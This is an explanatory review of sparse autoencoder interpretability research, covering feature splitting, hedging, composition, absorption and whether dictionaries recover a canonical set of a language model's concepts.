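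Atoms can also have similar directions when their concepts have little in common. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) compares dictionaries of three sizes trained on astronomy texts. All three had an atom for luminous blue variables, a type of star. In the largest dictionary, this atom's nearest neighbours included atoms for Lyman break galaxies and for Lemaître-Tolman-Bondi models of the universe. These subjects have little in common with the stars apart from similar abbreviations (LBV, LBG and LTB).

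### Early reports in language models

The same paper credits Bricken and colleagues (2023) with first describing splitting. They trained dictionaries of increasing size on one layer of a small language model. The dictionary with 512 atoms had one atom for base64, a way of writing any data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary with 4,096 atoms had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded mainly to letters and another mainly to digits. The researchers could not make sense of the third until they decoded the strings and found that it responded to base64 that encoded readable text.

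The split between letters and digits reflects how the model's text is divided into tokens. Adjacent digits usually form a single token, so a digit token in base64 is unlikely to be followed by another. The digit atom therefore gave digits much lower scores as the next token than the letter atom did. Splitting revealed a distinction that the model used and that nobody had thought to look for.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) found several atoms for the apostrophe. One was active on apostrophes before "s", as in "let's", another on those in contractions such as "I'll" and "they'll", a third on those in "don't" and "wouldn't", and a fourth on those in names such as "O'Brien". Removing the first atom's contribution mainly lowered the model's score for "s" as the next token. These narrower atoms are plausibly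 useful to the model, because a general apostrophe atom would not indicate whether to continue with "s", "ll" or "t".

### Why training favours narrow atoms

In these examples the pieces seem to correspond to something in the model, but an SAE would have a reason to produce narrow atoms anyway. Suppose that a layer represents a dog of breed *k* by the activation *u* + 0.5*v*ₖ. The direction *u* is common to all dogs and *v*ₖ is specific to the breed. All these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Three dictionaries could describe the activations:

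| Dictionary | Squared error | Sum of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One "dog" atom | 0.25 | 1 |
| One atom per breed | 0 | 1.118 |
| A "dog" atom plus breed atoms | 0 | 1.5 |

The single "dog" atom points along *u*, so it leaves out 0.5*v*ₖ, which has squared length 0.25. An atom for one breed can point along the whole activation and rebuild it exactly with a weight equal to the activation's length, √(1 + 0.25) ≈ 1.118. The third dictionary also rebuilds the activation exactly, but with a weight of 1 on *u* and 0.5 on *v*ₖ.

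The sparsity penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights, so it is lower for breed atoms alone than for the combination. Training therefore drops "dog", even though *u* is part of every activation. Once each weight has its best value, the breed atoms have the lowest total loss of the three options at every penalty strength that leaves any atom active, provided the dictionary has enough atoms for all the breeds. Their loss is lower even than that of the single "dog" atom, which has the smallest weight, because the penalty also shrinks weights.

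The breed atoms' common origin still shows in their cosine similarity, which is 1/1.25 = 0.8 for any two. A user could notice that they form a cluster, but no atom stands for what they share. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of separate atoms for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, although the general concept may be what affects the model's behaviour.

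Replacing the penalty with a fixed number of active atoms doesn't remove the incentive to split. If only one atom can be active, breed atoms rebuild the activation exactly, while the combined dictionary has to leave out either *u* or *v*ₖ. If several can be active, using breed atoms leaves more of the allowed number for the rest of the photograph. *C²R* (2026) argues that both kinds of sparsity rule favour splitting when reconstruction is equally good, because they score each input separately. The objective doesn't reward a dictionary for using the same atom to describe a terrier and a poodle.

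Some splits also result from where a category's activations lie. An atom in a standard SAE is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that one such atom can separate a category from everything else only if a flat boundary can. Suppose dogs have activations of −1 and 1 along some line and cats have 0. No single threshold can separate the dogs from the cats, but two atoms can cover the dogs, one on each side. A concept that occupies several dimensions can also be split. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) shows that such splitting is unavoidable if the reconstruction must be accurate and fewer atoms can be active together than the concept has dimensions.

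### Finer structure or a product of the method

Researchers disagree about how to interpret splitting. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a network has many fine-grained features, with similar ones stored close together, and that a small dictionary merges similar ones into broader atoms. A larger dictionary would then show the network in more detail. The opposing view is that a larger dictionary divides concepts that the network represents as single units, because narrow atoms reduce the training loss.

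The dog example doesn't show that the method alone can cause splitting, because the activations contain the breed directions as well as the "dog" direction that the dictionary loses. Showing this would require data in which the finer categories don't exist.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, built such data. Each point in a space of 100 dimensions came from one of two Gaussians, which are round clouds of random points. The centres were at *μ* and −*μ*, with *μ* of length 2, which is far enough apart to identify a point's cloud more than 95 percent of the time. The ideal dictionary would seem to have two atoms, one pointing towards each centre, and SAEs with only two atoms learned roughly this for a range of penalties.

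The researchers compared the best two-atom dictionary of this kind with one of 1,000 atoms, whose directions they drew at random from a copy of the same two clouds, tuning only the copy's scale. The random dictionary had a lower total of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty at every penalty strength up to about 7. Above that, the two-atom dictionary was almost never active. More data would not reverse the result, because the researchers had not fitted the random directions to a particular sample. SAEs trained with many atoms on the same data also learned to use many of them.

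Two atoms do badly because they cannot reconstruct most of the random scatter. The average squared length of a point is 104, of which 100 comes from scatter and 4 from *μ*. Two atoms along *μ* and −*μ* can reconstruct only what lies on one line, so they leave an average squared error of at least 99. A thousand atoms in different directions can also reconstruct some of the scatter, which improves the objective even though the scatter contains no further categories. Splitting therefore need not reflect finer categories. The example does not show that scatter is the usual cause of splitting in language models, whose activations may contain much less unstructured variation.

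Makelov and colleagues also found a suspicious split in GPT-2 small, an early language model. They used sentences such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which the model should complete with "Bob". One attribute that matters here is whether the correct name came first or second. It has only two values, yet SAEs trained on part of one attention head spread it over ten or more atoms. Each atom was active on a small set of sentences with the same value. These sets hardly overlapped, and the researchers could find no clear meaning in them.

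In the same part of the network, the researchers also looked for atoms that represented the repeated name ("Alice" in the example). They never found them for more than 22 of the 216 names, even with dictionaries of 8,192 atoms, so the dictionary was not simply using up spare atoms. Overfitting doesn't fully explain the position atoms either, because SAEs trained from different random starting points or on different sentences learned position atoms that were more similar than chance would predict. The atoms therefore reflect something regular in the activations, but that regularity could be a byproduct of the training objective.

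Another of their experiments suggests that the network uses position as a single attribute. They averaged the activations for each of its two values, then changed a sentence's value by subtracting one average and adding the other. In over 80 percent of cases, this led to the same prediction as inserting the activations from a sentence that had the other value. Editing position with the SAE was also possible but required changing more atoms. One direction per value is enough to control the behaviour, which makes ten different roles less likely. Makelov and colleagues caution that the two-valued attribute may not be part of the best sparse description of the network.

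### Testing whether the pieces have different effects

Intervening on the atoms should distinguish the two readings. If the atoms are sub-concepts, they should change the output in different ways, but if the method has divided a single concept, they should all have the same effect. In the dog example, if later layers use only *u*, to distinguish dogs from cats, every breed atom would have the same effect. If later layers use *v*ₖ to name the breed, the effects would differ. The dictionary is identical in both cases, so neither the atoms' directions nor the images that activate them can show which reading is correct.

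Comparing effects is less simple than it sounds. Suvorikova and colleagues define the causal similarity of two atoms by removing each atom's contribution and comparing the resulting changes in output on the same inputs. If the output responds linearly to the activation, this equals

activation similarity × cos(*Jd*₁, *Jd*₂),

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the atoms' directions and *J* is the matrix that converts a change in activation into a change in output. The atoms of a clean split are never active together, so the first factor is 0 and so is the causal similarity, even if the atoms have exactly the same effect when active. To tell redundant pieces from sub-concepts, one has to look at the second factor.

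For two breed atoms, that factor is 1 if the later layers respond only to *u*, 0 if they respond only to the breed directions, and 0.8 if they pass on both parts unchanged. Real networks are not linear, so researchers would have to estimate the effects by experiment, for example by adding each direction to the same set of activations.

Removing atoms one at a time can also understate their importance. *Many Are My Names* (2026), which studies the personas of a chat model, notes that when several atoms carry overlapping information, the others still supply it after one is removed. The model can also recover the information from other tokens. As a result, a set of important atoms may all look equally unimportant. The paper argues that steering is a better test, because the remaining atoms cannot mask the effect of an added signal.

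The size of an effect matters as well as its direction. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) measures both when it compares the effect of removing an atom with the effect of removing its match in a second SAE. A match whose effect has the right direction but half the size has an error of 0.25, which just passes. No single atom can match one that the second SAE has split, so the paper also tries weighted sums of that SAE's atoms. The same measure could compare the pieces of a split with each other if the interventions use the same inputs.

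Atoms whose directions are almost identical are an easier case, because adding either direction to the same activation will usually have almost the same effect. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, evaluated hundreds of SAEs and found that in some of them, the atoms with the largest share of the total activation were especially likely to have near-duplicates. This is evidence of redundancy but not necessarily of splitting, since two near-duplicates may be active on the same inputs. The base64 atoms for letters and digits, by contrast, favour different next tokens, so the pieces of at least some splits have different effects. A result for one split is weak evidence about another, so a user has to test each split separately.

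Apparently no one has tested whether the position attribute's ten or more atoms in GPT-2 small have distinct causal roles. Shi and colleagues found no study showing that they do in their 2026 survey.

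## Merging and absorption

Merging occurs when one atom covers what people treat as several concepts. Polysemantic neurons have the same problem, and researchers train dictionaries partly to avoid it. But the training can itself create merged atoms in three ways, each with a different cause.

In hedging, a concept has no atom of its own, and part of it ends up in the atom for a related concept. In composition, a frequent combination such as "red triangle" gets a single atom instead of separate atoms for "red" and "triangle". In absorption, the atom for a narrow concept also represents a broader concept that always accompanies it, and the broader concept's own atom is inactive when the narrow concept is present. For example, an atom for the word "short" may also represent "starts with S".

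### Hedging

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) found in *Feature Hedging* that when a dictionary has too few atoms to represent every concept, training mixes the missing concepts into existing atoms that are correlated with them.

Suppose a parent concept occurs alone in 30 percent of activations and together with a narrower child concept in another 10 percent. The child never occurs without the parent, just as every terrier is a dog. If the parent's direction is (1, 0) and the child's is (0, 1), the activations are (1, 0) for the parent alone, (1, 1) for both and (0, 0) for neither. A dictionary with a single atom along (1, 0) misses the child in 10 percent of activations, which gives an average squared error of 0.1. Tilting the atom to about (0.96, 0.29) adds an error of 0.084 when the parent occurs alone but reduces the error from 1 to 0.445 when both occur. The average falls to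 0.3 × 0.084 + 0.1 × 0.445 ≈ 0.070, so training tilts the atom, which then no longer represents the parent alone.

The mixing is therefore caused by the reconstruction error, not the sparsity penalty. In experiments with a parent and child concept, a stronger penalty did not remove the mixing, because tilting the atom does not change which inputs activate it. When the second concept could also occur by itself, a strong enough penalty did help, because the tilted atom was active more often. When two concepts seldom occurred together, the atom for one included a negative amount of the other, and the penalty again made no difference.

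To measure hedging in a real language model, the researchers trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B, then added 64 atoms to each and continued training. For comparison, they also continued training a copy without the new atoms. If an old atom had contained part of a concept, its direction should lose that part once the concept has its own atom. They therefore measured how far the old directions moved along the new ones and subtracted the movement along random directions. Hedging was by far worst in dictionaries with 4,096 atoms or fewer, but it still occurred even with 65,536.

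When an atom was added to an SAE with 8,192 atoms, it came to respond to style sheets in the code of web pages. The existing atom that lost most along the new atom's direction responded to "rel", an attribute that web pages use mainly to link style sheets. That existing atom had apparently contained some of the style-sheet concept.

A dictionary with enough atoms can still mix concepts if it can use too few of them at a time. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) generated activations from 50 correlated concepts, with an average of 11 present at a time, and trained SAEs with 50 atoms. When an average of 11 atoms were active, the SAE recovered the concepts exactly. When the average was 5, every atom contained parts of other concepts. When it was 18, some atoms were mixtures but many were still correct.

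The SAE with 5 active atoms had a squared error of 2.73, whereas the correct dictionary, also limited to 5 active atoms, had an error of 4.88. An atom that contains a bit of several correlated concepts makes up for some of the concepts that the SAE has to leave out. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the number of active atoms is too low, training moves away from the correct dictionary even if it starts there. This undermines the common practice of preferring the SAE with the lowest error for a given number of active atoms, since that would mean rejecting the correct dictionary.

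Negative mixing may be especially common in language, where most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the hypothetical example of an atom for French poetry that contains a negative amount of "Harry Potter".

Nobody knows how many concepts a real language model uses at once. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, the SAEs that best detected labelled concepts had around 200 active atoms. In SAEs with fewer active atoms, the atoms' directions overlapped much more, as they did in the synthetic data when atoms contained parts of the same concepts. Many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active atoms, so they probably mix concepts, although this evidence is indirect.

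### Composition

A sparsity penalty can also favor combining concepts that the dictionary could represent separately. Till (2024) argued in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?* that the penalty rewards atoms for common combinations of concepts. Suppose "red" and "triangle" have perpendicular directions of length 1. Separate atoms describe a red triangle with two weights of 1, which sum to 2. An atom of length 1 pointing halfway between them describes it just as accurately with a single weight of √2, or about 1.41. If the SAE instead limits the number of active atoms, the combined atom uses one where separate atoms would use two.

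The saving depends on the "red" and "triangle" atoms being inactive on red triangles. The encoder can keep them inactive with negative weights. If the "red" atom's activation is the amount of red minus the amount of triangle, it is 1 on a red square and 0 on a red triangle.

The combination can even displace a rarer concept. Suppose that "red" occurs alone in 20 percent of activations, "triangle" alone in 20 percent, both together in 10 percent and "metallic" alone in 1 percent. A dictionary of three atoms could describe every activation with one atom per concept. But if the weight λ on the sparsity penalty is above about 0.16, the total loss is lower with atoms for "red", "triangle" and "red triangle" and none for "metallic". Stronger penalties and more frequent combinations therefore make composition worse. A larger dictionary may have room for "metallic" but also has room for more combinations.

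Till used this argument to offer another explanation of splitting. Bricken and colleagues had found an atom for the word "the" in mathematical prose, and a larger dictionary had separate atoms for "the" in different branches of mathematics. They took this as a sign that the model has many fine-grained features. Till suggested that the model may represent only "the" and the topic, and that the larger dictionary has room for more combinations of the two. The atoms have similar directions, as they would if they all contained "the", but Bricken and colleagues' explanation also predicts this. If Till is right, these atoms split "the" and also merge it with topics.

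*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024) reports an experiment designed to show composition. Each input had two properties, like colour and shape, with two possible values each. A small network compressed these inputs into two dimensions, and SAEs trained on its activations mostly learned the four combinations instead of the four separate values.

Readers objected that in the first version of the data, the two properties always had the same strength, so every activation was a multiple of one of the four combinations. Nothing in the activations showed that the separate values were more basic, and the lead researcher agreed that the SAEs had described the data correctly. In a second version, the strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly. The penalty can explain this, because if the properties are perpendicular and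 each strength is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, the weights sum to 0.94 on average with atoms for the combinations, compared with 1 with atoms for the separate values.

### Why absorption lowers the loss

Absorption requires a parent and a child, as in the hedging example, but a dictionary with room for both. The parent again occurs alone with probability 0.3 and together with its child with probability 0.1. This table gives the sum of the weights in each case and on average:

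| Dictionary | Parent alone | Parent and child | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate atoms | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Child's atom carries both | 1 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Child's atom carries both, all atoms have length 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0.441 |

With separate atoms along (1, 0) and (0, 1), the average is 0.3 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5. If the child's atom points along (1, 1), it can describe both concepts with a weight of 1, and the average falls to 0.4. This atom is longer than the others, which makes its weight artificially small, so many SAEs require every atom to have length 1. The weight is then √2, and the average is 0.3 + 0.1 × 1.41 = 0.441, still less than 0.5. The reconstruction is perfect in all three cases, so they differ only in the sparsity penalty.

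The parent's atom still points along (1, 0), but it must be inactive when the child is present. Its encoder can read along (1, −1), which gives 1 for the parent alone and 0 for the parent and child together. Someone who looked only at the atom's direction would see a perfect match for the parent. In hedging, by contrast, the encoder's direction and the atom's direction both shift towards the child.

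The proof in *A is for Absorption* also covers partial absorption. If the child's atom carries a share δ of the parent, the parent's own atom has a weight of 1 − δ when both are present. The average penalty is then 0.5 − 0.1δ, so more absorption always lowers it. *C²R* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that absorption has this advantage even when the two concepts differ in strength. The advantage also exists in SAEs that limit the number of active atoms, because absorption uses one atom where separate concepts need two.

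These proofs compare particular arrangements of two atoms and assume that the rest of the dictionary doesn't interfere, so they don't show that a trained dictionary will absorb a given concept. Some other arrangement could have a lower loss, and training might not find the best one. The version in *A is for Absorption* also assumes that the concepts are perpendicular, that their strengths never vary and that the child never occurs alone.

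Small SAEs trained on synthetic data learned complete absorption when strengths were fixed and the hierarchy was strict. They learned what the researchers call partial absorption when either assumption failed. When the parent's strength varied, the parent's atom had a weight of only 0.22 on an input that contained both concepts at full strength, and became inactive when the parent's strength fell to 0.75. When the child occurred without the parent 5 percent of the time, the parent's atom had a weight of 0.67 instead of 1 on inputs with both.

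Absorption gets worse when the dictionary is larger, because it has atoms for more of the child concepts, and when fewer atoms are active. Hedging gets worse when the dictionary is smaller, so changing the size alone reduces one problem but worsens the other.

### The first-letter experiment

To look for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, the researchers had the model name the first letter of a word, a task with known answers. They gave it a few examples, then a prompt such as "dog has the first letter:". They also trained linear probes to read the first letter from the activations at the word and looked for the SAE atoms closest to each probe.

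One SAE in an early layer had about 16,000 atoms, one of which seemed to represent "starts with S", with an F1 score of 0.81. This atom was active on most words beginning with S but not on "short", although the probe classified that word correctly and the model could spell it. An atom that responded to variants of "short" was active instead.

The "short" atom's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, about a fifth of the main atom's. But the "short" atom was about five times as active on "short" as the main atom was on other words, so it contributed a similar amount along the probe's direction.

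To check whether the model used this contribution, the researchers set each active atom to zero in turn and measured how far the score for "S" fell relative to the average score for the other letters. Removing the "short" atom had a far larger effect than removing any other. They then took the probe's "starts with S" direction out of the "short" atom and repeated the test. Removing what was left of the atom had no significant effect. The atom therefore affected the score through its component along the "starts with S" direction.

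To estimate how common this is, the researchers counted a case of absorption when the probe identified the letter, all the main atoms for that letter were inactive and one other atom clearly had the largest effect on the answer. It also had to point at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of such cases divided by the number of words the probe correctly identified as beginning with the letter. The researchers found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds trained on Gemma 2 2B and smaller sets trained on two other language models.

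The measured rates are probably too low for this task, because the measure misses partial absorption and absorption spread across several atoms. It also fails after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B. By then the model has copied the letter from the word to the end of the prompt, where it produces the answer, so removing an atom at the word has little effect. SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs, avoids this problem by measuring how much each atom contributes to the probe's direction (Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili, 2025, *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*). This works in every layer but does not show that the model uses the contribution.

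Spelling is a good way to prove that absorption exists, because the labels are certain, but the rates may not apply to other concepts. Every word has exactly one first letter, so an atom for a word always has a parent to absorb. Few concepts that people want to monitor form such a strict hierarchy. A deceptive answer may be about medicine, for example, but most answers about medicine are not deceptive.

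### Using a merged atom as a detector

Absorption is dangerous for anyone who uses an atom to detect a concept, because they cannot find it by looking at the inputs that activate the atom. Those inputs may all fit the atom's name, but they do not include the ones that contain the concept and do not activate the atom.

In the example with probabilities 0.3 and 0.1, the parent's atom has perfect precision and detects 75 percent of the parent's occurrences, for an F1 of 0.86. Despite this high score, its errors are systematic, because it misses the parent whenever the child is also present. Chanin and colleagues give the example of an atom for US cities that is inactive on New York and Detroit because those cities have their own atoms. A monitor for dangerous requests could similarly miss every request of one kind, and testing it on other kinds would not reveal the gap.

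Changing the threshold cannot help where the atom is completely inactive. A user could add the atoms that have absorbed the concept, but finding them requires labelled examples of each kind. The user could also train a probe on those examples, and in the first-letter experiment the probes detected the letters better than any SAE atom did.

Hedging causes different errors. If "dog" and "leash" are correlated and the "dog" atom contains some of "leash", the atom can falsely activate on a leash without a dog. If the atom contains a negative amount of "cat", it activates less strongly on a dog when a cat is also in the picture. Composition, like absorption, leads to missed cases, because the "red" atom may be inactive on red triangles.

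Merged atoms are also unreliable for changing a model's behaviour. In a separate test from the first-letter study, researchers switched off the atom for a word's real first letter and switched on the atom for another letter. In the best SAEs this often changed the model's answer, but it worked completely on some words and not at all on others. Absorption would explain this, since switching off "starts with S" has no effect on "short". Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that mixing also explains some disappointing steering results, because adding one atom's direction adds parts of many concepts, in combinations the model never encounters.

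### When the network does the merging

All of this assumes that the network represents the concepts separately. If two concepts nearly always occur together in the training data, the network may not have learned to distinguish them, and a merged atom could accurately describe what it does. Zhang and colleagues make the related point that an atom active on tigers and cars defines a single set of inputs, and counts as two concepts only because people have separate words for them.

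The synthetic experiments cannot resolve this objection because the researchers chose the concepts themselves. The hedging measurements on Gemma 2 2B come closer to resolving it. Adding atoms to the dictionary changed the old atoms even though the language model stayed the same, so the exact mixture in the old atoms cannot have been a property of the model. This doesn't prove that the new atoms are correct.

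The dictionary's training data could also cause the merging. *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* proposes that a model's features should be a property of its weights, recognisable without access to the full dataset. One could therefore train a second dictionary on the same model, using texts in which the two concepts are no longer correlated. If the concepts get separate atoms, the first dictionary's data caused the merging. If they still share an atom, even though the dictionary has enough atoms to separate them, the model is more likely to be responsible. This test cannot be used for "short" and "starts with S", because the word starts with S in every text.

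Changing the parts of a merged concept separately would give the most direct evidence. Till suggests checking whether the direction for a combination is the sum of the directions for its parts. Suppose the activation for a red triangle also contains a component that appears only when "red" and "triangle" are both present. If removing this component changes the output, the network uses the combination as a concept in its own right. If removing only the "red" component has the same effect on red triangles as on red squares, the network also uses "red" separately. Both could be true, in which case an accurate dictionary would need atoms for "red", "triangle" and the combination. Shi and colleagues likewise require an intervention for strong claims about a feature.

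The first-letter experiment provides some of this evidence for "short". The probe's direction is the same for all words beginning with S, and the model relied on the "short" atom's component along that direction to name the letter. At least in this case, the model seems to use "starts with S" as a separate concept, which the dictionary merged with the word "short". The evidence about the "rel" atom is weaker, because the shift in its direction does not show whether later layers treat links to style sheets differently from other links.

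## Whether there is one correct set of concepts

When we say that a dictionary has split or merged a network's concepts, we assume that the network has a definite set of them. Many researchers have hoped to find that set. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) discusses the hope that a full list of a model's concepts might even let people verify that the model never lies.

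The hope is that a network has a complete, unique and indivisible set of basic concepts, and that a large enough dictionary will find it. Complete means that the set covers everything the network represents, unique means that no other set would do equally well, and indivisible means that none of its concepts is made of smaller ones. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call such a set canonical and argue, in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't find one.

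### The argument for basic units

A recent theorem supports the hope that there is one correct set of concepts. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) assume a strict version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every activation is a sum of at most *K* directions from a set of *M*, with nonnegative weights. They also assume that the directions are distinct enough for the weights to be recoverable from the activation, and that the concepts occur in enough combinations and strengths. Under these conditions, no other set of *M* similarly distinct directions can reconstruct every activation exactly using at most *K* at a time. No similarly distinct set of any size can do so with fewer than *K*, and one with fewer than *M* directions would need at least 2*K* for some activations.

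The condition on strengths matters because if "red" and "triangle" always had equal strength, a single "red triangle" atom could represent every red triangle in place of the two separate atoms. If the strengths vary independently, the activations for red triangles spread over part of a plane, which a single direction cannot cover.

The theorem doesn't show that real activations meet its conditions, and it requires exact reconstruction, whereas SAE training allows some error. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that such a strong conclusion could count as evidence against the hypothesis. They therefore derive testable predictions. If each concept sometimes occurs without each of the others, and the dictionary's sparsity is right, a dictionary too small to hold every concept should still contain the most common ones. Larger dictionaries should keep those concepts and add rarer ones.

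### Moving atoms between dictionaries

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues trained eight SAEs, with 768 to 98,304 atoms, on one layer of GPT-2 small and moved atoms between them, a method they call stitching. An SAE's output is a sum of its atoms' contributions, so they could add an atom from a larger dictionary to a smaller one and measure how the reconstruction error changed. A lower error means the atom carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked, while a higher error means the smaller dictionary already had that information, which the sum now includes twice.

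Suppose an activation contains 2 units of a concept. A dictionary that lacks the concept has a squared error of 4, and adding an atom for it with a weight of 2 reduces the error to 0. If the same atom is added to a dictionary that already reconstructs the 2 units, the dictionary produces 4 units and its squared error rises from 0 to 4.

Testing every combination would take too long, so the researchers compared the atoms' directions and classed an atom as new if its cosine similarity to every atom in the smaller dictionary was below 0.7. Of the 1,536 atoms in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 were new, and adding them all to the smallest one cut its error by almost 10 percent. One of the new atoms responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest counterparts in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of about 0.3. When this atom was active, the smaller dictionary's error was 22 percent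 higher than usual, compared with 13 percent for the larger dictionary.

The other atoms resembled ones in the smaller dictionary, so the researchers used them to replace those counterparts. The swaps lowered the error further on average and reduced the number of active atoms. Some of the replacement atoms resembled several atoms in the smaller dictionary, as an atom for "blue square" would resemble those for "blue" and "square".

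The smaller dictionary was therefore coarser than the larger one and also left things out. Even the largest was probably incomplete, since the last doubling in size still lowered the error from 1.21 to 1.14. But Peng and colleagues' theory also predicts that small dictionaries are incomplete, so the result is evidence against treating any of these SAEs as canonical but not against the existence of basic concepts.

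The number of atoms counted as new depends on the similarity threshold. The researchers chose 0.7 after exploring the GPT-2 results. For two public SAEs trained on Gemma 2, they used 0.4 because atoms above that level already tended to make the reconstruction worse. The same similarity score can therefore mean different things in different models.

Comparing directions also ignores when atoms are active. In the two smallest GPT-2 dictionaries, direction was still a good guide to activation. Among pairs of atoms whose directions had a similarity above 0.5, that similarity accounted for 87 percent of the variation in how similarly the atoms activated. Absorption can make direction a worse guide, because an atom can keep the right direction while staying inactive on many of its concept's inputs.

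### A dictionary of a dictionary

To test whether SAE atoms are indivisible, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the 49,152 atoms in a GPT-2 SAE, instead of on activations. The second SAE reconstructed each direction from about four of its own 2,304 atoms and explained 55.47 percent of the variance in the directions. An atom for Albert Einstein broke down into science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with E, and one for the Android operating system into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

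When Leask and colleagues gave a language model descriptions of the second-level atoms that made up one first-level atom, the model picked that atom out of five candidates 73 percent of the time. The second-level atoms also had similar directions to the atoms of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. The researchers conclude that atoms in large dictionaries are often combinations of atoms from smaller ones.

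The second-level dictionary left almost 45 percent of the variance unexplained, which could include whatever is specific to Einstein. Whether a direction looks like a combination also depends on the starting dictionary, since one could describe each breed of dog as a modified "dog" or "dog" as a blend of breeds. In the earlier example, each breed had the activation *u* + 0.5*v*ₖ, so "dog", along *u*, has a cosine similarity of 0.89 to each breed. Adding four breed atoms gives a direction with a similarity of 0.97 to "dog", because the shared part adds up while the differences point in separate directions.

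Leask and colleagues treat a small dictionary's atoms as the components of a large dictionary's atoms, and Peng and colleagues do the reverse. One atom in Peng and colleagues' dictionary of 4,096 responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers franchise. They rebuilt its direction from atoms in a dictionary of 131,072, which had separate atoms for these subjects. They use the large dictionary's atoms as stand-ins for the basic units and call the small dictionary's atoms "molecules". Both methods decompose only the atoms' directions, so neither shows which concepts are basic to the network.

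### Which atoms persist as dictionaries grow

Peng and colleagues tested whether atoms from small dictionaries persist in larger ones, using two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70 percent of the atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionaries had a match in all five larger dictionaries, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. When the researchers compared activations instead of directions, 60 to 66 percent had a match. If larger dictionaries only divided concepts more finely, few atoms from a small dictionary would persist in a much larger one. Common atoms were more likely to persist than rare ones, as the theory predicts.

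Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 percent of their dictionary directions. For principal component analysis (PCA), the overlap was at most 15 percent and usually close to zero, so the similarity of the texts alone doesn't explain the SAEs' agreement.

Some broad concepts disappeared as dictionaries grew, then returned in the largest ones. For example, the best atom for detecting inputs that begin with "a" became less accurate at first, then improved. This dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use as many active atoms as the largest, which suggests that too strict a limit on active atoms had caused the concept to split.

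These results are good evidence that the directions SAEs find are not arbitrary, but they don't show that the embedding models use the persistent concepts. About 30 percent of the atoms in the 4,096-atom dictionaries did not persist. Leask and colleagues studied the activations of single words inside a language model, which may behave differently from embeddings of whole texts.

### When concepts are identifiable

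Different dictionaries can fit the same activations equally well. Concepts are identifiable if a method's assumptions rule out all but one dictionary. In *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) define this formally for a network whose activation is an invertible linear mixture of the concepts' strengths. A method identifies the concepts if it is guaranteed to recover those strengths, though possibly in a different order or on different scales. For example, it may list "beak length" before "wingspan" or measure either in different units, but it must not combine the two.

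PCA meets this standard if the concepts are uncorrelated, differ in variance and lie at right angles to each other. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose readings are statistically independent. It works for directions at any angle, but only if the concepts are independent and at most one of them is normally distributed.

An example with two concepts shows why the distribution matters. Suppose each has a strength of 1 or −1, decided by a separate coin toss. If we read the activations along directions rotated by 45 degrees, one reading is always 0 and the other is 1.41 or −1.41. These readings depend on each other, so ICA does not select the rotated directions. But if both strengths follow the same normal distribution, the cloud of activations looks the same after any rotation, and no analysis of it can recover the original directions.

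Real concepts are often correlated. Leemann and colleagues describe a classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern, apparently because most jack-o'-lanterns in its images had dark backgrounds. To separate correlated concepts, they propose using how each concept affects the image. If small changes to each concept alter different pixels, as with a bird's wings and legs, one can search for directions whose gradients highlight separate parts of the image. They prove that this identifies the concepts if the network also ignores image changes unrelated to them. A less restrictive version requires only that the concepts' effects on the pixels be at right angles.

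These theorems assume that a layer has as many dimensions as there are concepts. When concepts outnumber dimensions, sparsity has to rule out the alternatives, as in Peng and colleagues' theorem. Either way, identifying the concepts depends on assumptions that are hard to check in a network whose concepts are unknown.

### Whether training runs agree

A more practical test of uniqueness is to retrain the same SAE from different random starting weights. This test is useful because other measures can be misleading. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations.

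Published results differ widely on how many atoms two dictionaries share. When Leask and colleagues compared GPT-2 dictionaries of the same size, 94 percent of the atoms had a counterpart with a similarity above 0.7. Paulo and Belrose found that two runs shared only 42 percent of their atoms in 32,768-atom dictionaries for the language model Pythia 160M, and 30 percent in 131,072-atom dictionaries for Llama 3 8B. Even with nine runs on Pythia, about 35 percent of the atoms in a given run appeared in no other. Some of these had a clear meaning, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its closest match in another run was unrelated.

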